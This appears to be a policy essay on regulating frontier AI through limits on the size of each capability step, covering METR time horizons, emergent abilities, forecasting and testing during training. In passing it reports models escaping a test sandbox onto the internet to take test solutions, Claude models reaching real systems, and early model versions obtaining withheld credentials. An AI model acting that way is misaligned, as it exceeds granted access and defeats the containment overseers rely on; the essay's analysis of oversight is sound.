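The horizon also matters for supervision, because anyone who hands work to an agent has to decide how much it may do before a person checks the result. A model with a 40-hour horizon that works five times as fast as a person could do a week's work in eight hours, perhaps overnight with nobody watching. Under a limit of k = 2, its successor could handle tasks up to twice as long, so the people who check its work would know roughly what to prepare for. The link is loose, because a sensible supervisor would not hand over tasks the model fails half the time. But Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had grown mainly because models had become more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes, reasoning and using tools. A model would need the same skills to do AI research by itself or to carry out a long attack.

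### Running out of long tasks

To find a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. The strongest models of 2026 completed too many of the tasks, and in February METR (2026) reported that even its enlarged suite was nearly saturated. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 solved some of the suite's hardest problems, which left little to set an upper bound on its ability. The newsletter quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

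In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long. In October, Nguyen and Fithian still gave Mythos Preview as the last model on the chart. For about six months, a regulator with a limit on time horizons would have had no usable figure for new frontier models. If the horizon doubles every four months, it nearly triples in six.

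Like pretraining loss, a saturated task suite gives a lower bound on ability but not the upper bound that a step limit needs. The regulator could treat any model that exceeds the suite's range as a breach, but would then have to block every frontier model until someone wrote harder tasks.

The November revision extends the range, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing people becomes very expensive as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian say that METR typically collects about four attempts per task. At that rate, timing twenty tasks that each take a working month would require 80 months of skilled labour, and some of the attempts would fail. The alternative is to estimate the times, as METR did for all but 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more in its January suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on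 Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the lengths of the tasks added in November as estimates too. If experts guess that a task takes 80 hours when it takes 50, the ratio of task lengths between a model that can just do it and an older model will be too large by a factor of 1.6.

### Other fields

METR says that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. In follow-up work on other fields, it found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

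A limit on the ratio between generations can still work when a model's time horizon differs across fields. If the horizon is 2 hours in software and 2 minutes in another field, and both double from one generation to the next, the ratio is 2 in each. But if the horizons grow at different rates, METR's suite could miss a large gain in biology, for example. Separate limits for each hazard would help, as they would with capability indices, but each would need its own set of timed tasks.

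The method may not work in some fields, because it assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between the two for tasks that involve understanding video, and that another group found the same in 2026 across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where human time barely predicts success, the fitted curve is almost flat, and a small improvement in the success rate can move the 50% point a long way. In the curve above, a gain of 0.2 in α multiplies the horizon by 2^(0.2 ÷ β), which is about 1.3 when the slope β is 0.57 and 4 when it is 0.1.

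### Tidy tasks and untidy work

METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, which often involves other people and has no automatic score. The original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

The November revision includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards such tasks and was not surprised by the results. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, so it is likely to lengthen the horizon on those tasks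 first.

The difference may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal research tasks. METR had not tested the models, so Naam extrapolates their 80% horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For matching models, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model on 1 September, it is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes.

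These figures rest on a conversion from index scores, and an 80% horizon on real work is very sensitive to tasks nobody could have completed, so they do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, no model can exceed 80% at any length. A constant gap, whether a factor of 3 or 33, would also cancel in a ratio of two horizons. But Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

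If that is right, a limit based on tidy tasks could block a model that is only slightly more useful for real research. The opposite error would be more dangerous. A company might find a way to train judgement, and its next model might then pass with a ratio of 1.5 on tidy tasks despite improving far more at the open-ended work that most affects the pace of AI research. A regulator could guard against this by setting its own open-ended tasks, but people would have to grade them, and a company could dispute the grades.

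### Which success rate

A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon, and the two can grow at different rates. With o3 as the baseline, the first estimates for GPT-5 give a ratio of 137 ÷ 92 ≈ 1.5 at 50% and 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25 at 80%. A limit of k = 1.4 would therefore have blocked GPT-5 if applied to the 50% horizon but allowed it if applied to the 80% horizon. The difference grows over longer periods. By METR's estimates of February 2026, before it corrected the fitting mistake, the 50% horizon had grown more than 200-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, and the 80% horizon about 100-fold.

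The difference arises because METR gives each model its own slope, β. If two models share a slope, the ratio of their horizons is the same at every success rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that using a single slope for all models predicts unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. A regulator could adopt one slope and avoid most of the argument, but the 80% figure would still be sensitive to the shape of the curve. METR found in a March note that plausible alternatives could lower 50% horizons by 35% and raise 80% horizons by 100%.

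A higher success rate is not obviously better for a safety rule. An employer may want 80% or 99%, but an attacker who can try again needs only one success. But retrying helps less than "50% success" suggests. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. A 99% horizon would also be very hard to measure. METR says that it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. For example, if 2% of the tasks had faulty scoring, even a perfect model could not reach 99%.

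*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects to measuring time horizons at any fixed success rate, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. It proposes comparing a model with the people who attempted the same tasks, so a model that completes 40% of week-long tasks is ahead if people complete only 30%. METR gives little weight to its data on human failures, because the people it hired had poor incentives to finish long tasks. A step limit based on this comparison would also be subject to error in the human success rate, in addition to the errors in the two models' results.

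### Whether every doubling is the same step

A ratio limit treats the step from one hour to two hours as equal to the step from one month to two. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption within the range of METR's data. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI, then plotted difficulty against human time without assuming a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A model near the flat stretch could exceed a limit of k = 2 with a small improvement.

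Frontier models passed that stretch long ago, but nobody knows whether there is another one ahead. METR's older suite stops at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the relationship to stay straight beyond that. Doublings might get easier, because someone who can manage a one-month project can usually manage a two-month one. They might also get harder, because projects of that length tend to depend on other people and on decisions whose results take weeks to appear. A month-long task has to be a single piece of work whose parts depend on each other, since METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

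A doubling also matters more when tasks are longer. Two doublings from a 40-hour working week lead to 160 hours, or about a working month. A company might give a new researcher a project of that length with little supervision. These two doublings take about seven months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and two generations under k = 2. The two doublings from 4 minutes to 16 made much less difference to what anyone could delegate to a model.

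Nguyen and Fithian suggest that where time is a poor guide to difficulty, researchers could plot each model's estimated ability, α, directly. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. A regulator could limit the difference in α between two models, which would deal with the flat stretches. But α has no natural unit, and the rule would lose the connection to working time that made the horizon attractive.

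## When a small increase in compute brings a large jump in ability

A capability limit measures the gain in ability directly. A compute limit keeps that gain small only if compute and ability rise together, and a common objection is that they often do not:

1. A compute limit prevents large surprises only if equal steps in compute bring roughly equal steps in ability.
2. Some abilities appear abruptly as compute grows.
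3. A model within the limit can therefore be far more capable than its predecessor in some respect.

The second premise is not enough to support the conclusion. The objection succeeds only if abilities can jump within a step as small as the limit. An ability that goes from absent to strong while compute grows a hundredfold looks abrupt on most charts, but a limit of twofold growth per generation would spread that increase over about seven generations.

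### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They listed dozens of examples, including a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Scores for versions of GPT-3 stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Scores for Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, with the rise at about 10^23 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, also shows a large gain between the two biggest versions of GPT-3, and the biggest got 80.2% of three-digit additions right.

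If scores stay near zero until the ability appears, testing small models gives no warning. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM, a larger model, later did better than guessing without the major design change that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

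These examples are weaker evidence against a step limit than they look, because the models were far apart in compute. Training the two largest versions of GPT-3 took 2.3 × 10^22 and 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a ratio of about 13. If each generation could use at most twice the compute of the last, getting from the smaller model to the larger would take four generations. There was no GPT-3 model in between, so the results cannot show whether the ability would have risen steadily over those four generations or jumped in one of them.

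The amount of compute at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. On 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored close to random guessing, a mid-sized PaLM model did better with less training compute, perhaps because of better data. If a regulator listed the amount of compute at which each ability appears, the list would therefore go out of date.

### How scoring can create a jump

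In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only when every token is right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

When a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily, its accuracy on whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by how many tokens were wrong, and the sudden gains became smooth. When they added more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero turned out to be slightly above chance. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring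 methods, both all-or-nothing.

The same arithmetic applies to any task with many steps. Suppose a task has 30 steps and a single mistake ruins it:

- At 90% accuracy per step, the model completes the task with probability 0.90^30 ≈ 4%.
- At 97% accuracy per step, it completes the task with probability 0.97^30 ≈ 40%.

Scoring each step would show a gain of 7 percentage points, while scoring only the finished task would show a nearly tenfold improvement.

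How far a step limit would spread out this gain depends on how quickly accuracy per step, p, rises with compute. Suppose, for illustration, that −ln p falls in inverse proportion to the square root of training compute. Raising p from 90% to 97% would then take about twelve times as much compute. Success on the whole task would rise from 4% to 11% after one doubling of compute, 21% after two, 33% after three and 45% after four. A limit of 2, which lets each generation use at most twice the compute of the last, would therefore split one large jump into several smaller but noticeable rises. If the rule also set a minimum interval between generations, there would be time to react after each rise.

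Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in 2022. They found some support for it, since the loss on six emergent tasks improved even while the scores stayed flat. But they called it incomplete at best, because some abilities also emerged on multiple-choice tests, where there are no partly correct answers to ignore. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too, because the model gets full marks if it puts the right option even slightly ahead of the others. LaMDA's jumps on such tests disappeared under the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gives the right option.

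Even if the scoring explanation is correct, the jump can matter in practice. An attacker gains little from a program that gets 27 of 30 steps right. With ten independent attempts at the task above, the attacker has about a 35% chance of succeeding at least once using the older model, and over 99% using the newer one. A developer who measures each step might predict this change, but that would not make the attacker's gain any smaller.

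### How well developers can forecast abilities

Jumps would be less of a problem if companies could forecast them, because a regulator could then tighten the limit before a dangerous step. Researchers have tried to forecast test scores from compute and from loss, with mixed results.

For years, researchers struggled to predict how models would score on multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question tracked training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Comparing the correct answer only with the wrong options listed in the question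 lowered that share to about 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong lowered it further.

The score is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 20% to 30%, but raises that of a tempting wrong one from 15% to 35%. The larger model now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct option a higher probability than before. The Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, so a smoother score can remove a jump without making the result easy to forecast.

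In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and testing it on newer ones. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a measure of general ability, either the model's rating in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, or a combined score from several benchmarks. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier models, in percentage points.

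| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods started from the release date and ignored compute. They probably did better because the date also reflects algorithmic progress, which a count of operations leaves out. Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Arena ratings to forecast agents' scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. For January 2026, they predicted 54% with simple prompts and tools, and 87% with the best available ones. They warned that both figures might be too low because the method did not account for reasoning models such as o1.

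Forecasts are much more accurate when the training method stays the same. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models and fitted a direct formula:

−ln Q = A ÷ C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, and C is training compute. A and α were estimated separately for each benchmark. The formula can also describe multi-step tasks. If accuracy on each step follows it, so does the success rate on a 30-step task, with A 30 times as large.

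They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Methods that first predicted loss and then converted it into a score had errors about three times as large, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the score.

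A factor of 6.7 is well beyond a limit of 2, so a company under that limit should be able to forecast its next step about as well, provided little else changes. Krajewski and colleagues say the formula is reliable only once a model scores clearly above chance, and they left weaker results out of the fit. They kept the data and the training recipe fixed, and did not study post-training. When they trained on ordinary web text alone, scores in mathematics and code stayed near chance.

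The need for scores above chance is the most serious of these conditions, because a regulator would most like to forecast dangerous abilities that no current model has. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by making a benchmark easier. The model is given part of a worked solution, for example one with half the words hidden. Small models that fail the original problems then solve some of them, and their scores rise smoothly with both the amount of help and model size. A curve fitted to these results can predict how a large model will do without help.

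In one test, researchers used models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. The prediction was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%, while a standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. A company could use the method to estimate how close its current model is to a dangerous ability, but it would need worked solutions to suitable problems, and it could only check for abilities that someone had already thought of.

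Post-training is another source of error. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for about 7,000 models and estimated, for each amount of pretraining compute, a score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, this boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems. On four of six benchmarks, a boundary fitted to one period remained accurate in the next, when the share of newer models below it was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the boundary kept rising for the same amount of compute. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training recipe could raise any of the boundaries in the same way.

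### Thresholds within a training run

Some jumps in ability occur within very small steps in compute. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied small language models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. For much of a run, the model gave the right number a tiny probability, which then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next. After the earliest stage of training, these copies were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so halfway through the run the jump took only about 1.4% more compute.

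All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this result, because the probability itself jumped. The ability appeared when the model's *attention heads*, the parts that control which earlier tokens it draws on, learned the pattern the task needs. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, it gained most of the ability.

The timing was partly random. Among the smallest models, some runs learned the task early, some late and some never. Two models trained with the same compute could therefore differ in whether they had the ability. Larger models learned it sooner on average, and at the two largest sizes all ten runs succeeded.

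The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, and the tasks were very simple. An ability such as designing an experiment probably depends on many learned patterns, and if a model acquires them at different times, the ability may improve smoothly. But a frontier model might abruptly gain a narrow skill that is at the limit of what it can learn.

A compute limit would not catch this kind of jump, since no practical limit would block a 1.4% step. A loss limit would do little better, because one narrow ability affects few tokens in the test text. Some abilities may also become predictable only once loss falls below a certain level, according to research by Du and colleagues cited in the 2024 study of multiple-choice tests. A capability limit would catch the jump if the regulator's tests included the ability and gave it enough weight.

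### New methods

Reasoning training is the clearest recent example of a new method producing a jump in ability. OpenAI's o1 scored about 14 points higher than GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the same pretraining loss and probably little extra training compute. A limit on compute or loss would have allowed that step, while a 5-point limit on the index would have blocked it. A loss limit could still catch a jump that came from a better pretraining method.

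Whether a new method helps can also depend on the model's scale. Wei and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. One form of fine-tuning on instructions harmed the performance of models trained with 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less but improved that of models trained with 10^23. A company might reasonably conclude from its current model that a method is useless, and then find that it works well on the next one.

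Once a method is known to work, researchers often find ways to use it on smaller models. Instruction tuning at first seemed to need a model with 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behaviour from one with 11 billion. The method can therefore improve models that have already met the limit, and a capability limit would catch this only if someone retested them.

### Abilities that combine

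A model can also make a large practical advance by gaining the one ability it lacked. Suppose a cyberattack has three stages, and a model's success rates at them are 80%, 5% and 80%. Its chance of completing the attack is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8 ≈ 3%. If a successor raises the second rate to 60% and improves at nothing else, the chance rises to 38%. A capability index that averages many subjects might hardly move, because the model improved at only one thing. A broad index would probably have registered the change in the 30-step example, where the model improved a little at everything.

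Something close to this seems to have happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explains that an attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, code that uses it. Earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses. The findings from Mythos Preview that reached the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, contained one new flaw, of low severity, and four false alarms. The clear advance was in writing exploits. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which used the model to check their own software, also reported that it could chain several minor flaws into one serious exploit.

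Neither compute nor loss shows which abilities a model still lacks. Testing each stage of an attack separately might not reveal the danger either, unless the regulator multiplies the success rates together. The best test is probably to have the model attempt a whole attack. The UK's AI Security Institute runs *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a full sequence of steps. Mythos Preview completed one, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and every other model tested failed all ten.

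### What Anthropic knew before it tested Mythos Preview

Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, that the model was a larger jump than most of the company's earlier releases. To measure the jump, Anthropic divided the recent rate of gain on its capability index by the earlier rate. The result was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the company placed the boundary between the two periods. The error bars were large because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for the model.

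The gain in cyber skills was easier to see. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a later test on the same version of Firefox, Mythos Preview did so very reliably. It was also the first frontier model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours.

Before the full tests, early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic was worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread use by its own staff. An early version passed and went into internal use on 24 February 2026, about six weeks before selected partners received a stronger version. Anthropic says its testing revealed the leap in cyber skills. The general early signs justified caution, but a regulator deciding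 at that stage would have needed to know which abilities were about to improve.

New methods seem to have caused the jump. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to advances that human researchers made without significant help from AI. It admits that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the research details are sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information. If those advances made training more efficient, a compute limit would have allowed the resulting gain. To tighten the limit in time, a regulator would have had to learn of the advances before training finished and estimate their effect on a model that did not yet exist.

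## Abilities that can be measured only after training

Before a training run begins, a regulator can reject a plan that would exceed a compute limit, but nobody can test whether a model exceeds a capability limit until the model exists. By the time a test shows that it does, the company has already paid to train the model, thieves may have stolen it, and staff may be using it to build the next one.

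Testing a new model at full strength can be dangerous because evaluators have to contain it before they know how strong it is. The July attack on Hugging Face began as a capability test, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym without the filters that normally block risky cyber activity, so that it could measure the models' full ability. The models found a way onto the internet and took test solutions from one of Hugging Face's production databases. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems.

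### A forecast filed before training

A regulator could require the company to file a forecast before training. The filing would list the baseline, the compute planned for each stage, any new methods and the results of smaller trial runs. It would also give the expected gain in capability and its standard error, the typical size of the forecast's mistakes. The regulator would approve the run only if the gain was unlikely to exceed the limit.

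Suppose the limit is 6 index points, and the company forecasts a gain of 4 with a standard error of 2. The model breaks the limit if it comes out more than 2 points above the forecast, which is one standard error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of that is

1 − Φ((6 − 4) ÷ 2) = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 16%

where Φ(z) is the chance that a result falls below z standard errors above the forecast. To bring the chance down to 5%, the company needs a margin of 1.645 standard errors, so it can aim for a gain of at most

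6 − 1.645 × 2 ≈ 2.7 points

The margin is more than half of the limit. At the recent rate of 14 index points a year, the company loses about five weeks of progress per generation by lowering the target from 4 to 2.7. A more precise forecast would allow a higher target.

| Standard error | Chance of breach with a target of 4 | Highest target for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 16% | 2.7 |
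| 3 | 25% | 1.1 |

With a standard error above about 3.6, the company could not plan any improvement. Companies would therefore have a reason to forecast well, but also to exaggerate how well they forecast. To guard against exaggeration, the regulator could calculate the standard error from each company's past forecasting mistakes. With only five past forecasts, the calculated error is uncertain, so a cautious statistician would replace 1.645 with 2.015. The highest target would then be about 2.0.

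The calculation also assumes that large surprises are extremely rare. If the forecast gain is 4 points with a standard error of 2, a gain of 14 points, like the one from GPT-4o to o1, should happen less than once in three million generations. Forecasts are much more accurate when the training recipe stays the same, so the regulator should probably require a wider margin, or a trial run on a smaller model, whenever a filing lists a new method.

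Legislators would have to decide when to punish a company whose forecast was wrong. Punishing every breach of the limit would encourage companies to leave larger margins, but it would also punish honest mistakes. Punishing only false filings and departures from the plan would be fairer, but a company that made an honest mistake could then exceed the limit without penalty. Honest mistakes would be common enough to matter. If five companies each trained three generations a year, and each generation had an independent 5% chance of breach, the chance of at least one breach that year would be 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%.

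### Tests during training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains. A company could test these and stop when the gain gets close to the limit. The stopping point needs a margin too. If each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, the company would have to stop at a gain of about 4.4 points to keep the chance of a breach at 5%. If the remaining post-training usually adds another 3 points, it would have to stop at 1.4.

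Slow tests are another difficulty. While METR spends a week or more measuring a model's time horizon, the company must either leave thousands of chips idle or keep training a model that may already be too strong. A quick automated test avoids this but covers less.

Many companies already test during training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published as of December 2025. Nine of the frameworks covered the timing of tests, and eight included conditions for halting development.

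| Company | When its framework called for tests |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | During pretraining, after it and before release; at least every six months |
| Amazon | During training and before release |
| Meta | On a first checkpoint, with further tests if the results were strong enough |
| Google DeepMind | Before a new model's first release; capability tests might also follow pretraining or post-training |
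| OpenAI | Before release; on a checkpoint during development if forecasts suggested a severe risk |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold |

Naver's sixfold trigger comes close to measuring the increment, as did a rule in an earlier version of Anthropic's framework, since replaced. That rule required a full assessment once a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Both rules used the increment to trigger a test, but neither limited the size of the step. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly calls for light tests at chosen points, such as set amounts of training compute, and a full assessment before a model goes on the market.

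Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports the highest score among several snapshots on each automated test of chemical and biological skills. Trials with human participants and expert testers took longer, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot, after automated tests had suggested that it was about as capable as the final model in the relevant ways. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results from the final snapshots unless otherwise stated. Testing snapshots is therefore practical, but a rule for stopping training would also require the slow tests to finish in time.

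OpenAI already has something like a stop rule for bad behaviour. According to Campus Technology, automated monitors check reinforcement learning runs that use tools, and the company aims for an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity reaching them. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A capability rule could likewise pause training unless the company can show that the gain is still within the limit.

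### Tests between stages

A regulator could also require permission to move from pretraining to post-training. In the example, suppose that each stage contributes equally to the uncertainty. Each then has a standard error of about 1.4, because √(1.4² + 1.4²) ≈ 2. Once pretraining ends, the company can test the base model after a small amount of fine-tuning, and only the second uncertainty remains. (This ignores errors in the test.)

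- If the base model is as strong as forecast, the expected total gain is still 4, and the chance of breach falls from 16% to about 8%.
- If it is 1.5 points stronger, the expected total is 5.5, and the chance rises to about 36%.

In either case, the company would have to lower the expected total to about 3.7 to bring the chance down to 5%. That means cutting the planned post-training gain by 0.3 points if the base model is as strong as forecast, and by 1.8 points if it is 1.5 points stronger. A check between stages lets the company correct a bad forecast before it finishes the model. The check helps less when most of the gain and most of the uncertainty come from post-training.

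The last opportunity is a test after post-training, before staff start using the model. Anthropic used to let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it first held the 24-hour review described earlier, in which only a small group could use the model while teams ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. The review found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, but Anthropic later acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in internal use after the review. In several cases, early versions had obtained credentials that the company had deliberately withheld.

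That review tested alignment more than capability, but a capability test would face the same shortage of time. Anthropic found that a one-day deadline had focused attention on the most blatant failures, and that the tests had not put enough pressure on the model in long tasks. It still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it. A regulator would probably have to set a minimum testing period, since a company eager to use its new model has little reason to choose a long one.

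A model can also exceed the limit after it has passed its tests. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three ways in which a model can gain ability without further general training: more computing power while it runs, better tools and software around it, and access to restricted resources such as classified data. Microsoft's six-monthly tests could catch some of these gains. But if the company has already published the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), nobody can recall them.

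### What to do with a model that exceeds the limit

**Isolating the model** means encrypting it and stopping all work with it except testing. OpenAI did something close to this with an unreleased research model involved in the Hugging Face attack. It deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off its researchers' access. Isolation is quick and reversible, but it depends on the company's security, and staff still know how they made the model.

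Restricting a model's use allows some benefit from it while keeping it from most people. After tests showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself, Anthropic withheld it from general release. The company gave it to organisations that maintain important software and limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic states that its safety framework did not require this decision. The company kept using the model internally, so the restriction did little to reduce the risk that a very capable model would speed up the development of its successor.

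OpenAI placed tighter internal restrictions on GPT-6 Astra. In early August, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI encrypted the model's checkpoints and paused any work with Astra that did not meet the new security rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model also had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before more staff could have it.

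On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported limits on its strongest cyber functions. Under OpenAI's framework, a company may use and release a very capable model once its safeguards are good enough. A step limit would need a different remedy, because safeguards do not make the step smaller.

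Weakening the model makes the step smaller. The simplest way is to go back to the last checkpoint that passed. The company could also train the model to lose particular abilities, but it would then have to show that the abilities were gone and that a little more training would not bring them back.

**Deleting the model** prevents later theft, but doesn't help if someone has already copied it. An inspector would have to confirm that the company had destroyed every copy, including the later checkpoints. Researchers would also lose the chance to study a dangerous model under controlled conditions. And the company could train a similar model, perhaps stopping slightly earlier, because it would now know what its methods can achieve.

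**Counting the excess against the next generation** is the mildest remedy. If the limit is d and the model gains g, the next limit becomes

d − (g − d) = 2d − g

If the limit is 6 and a generation gains 7, the next may gain only 5, so the total over two generations is 12, the same as if each had gained 6. This preserves the long-run pace, but people still have to deal with a step larger than the limit. The adjustment also works badly after large jumps. After a gain of 14, the next limit would be −2, so the next generation could not improve at all.

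It seems sensible for the remedy to depend on how far a model exceeds the limit. In the example with a target of 4, a model that breaks the limit exceeds it by about 1 point on average, and a smaller allowance next time is a reasonable response to an excess of that size. A model 5 or 10 points over the limit should be isolated until an outside evaluator has studied it.

### Pressure to read the limit generously

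Suppose a company has spent a billion dollars on a model that scores 7 points above its baseline when the limit is 6. The company could argue that the extra point is within the measurement error, that one of the benchmarks was faulty, or that the old model would score higher with newer tools. Any of these claims could be true, so the regulator could not easily dismiss them. The company's customers and investors would also press for approval. The regulator would have to weigh a certain loss of a billion dollars against a harm that might never happen.

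The regulator can resist this pressure more easily if it settles the tests, the burden of proof and the remedies before training starts, when neither side knows the result. It also matters who runs the tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to be able to choose their own measures, and they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

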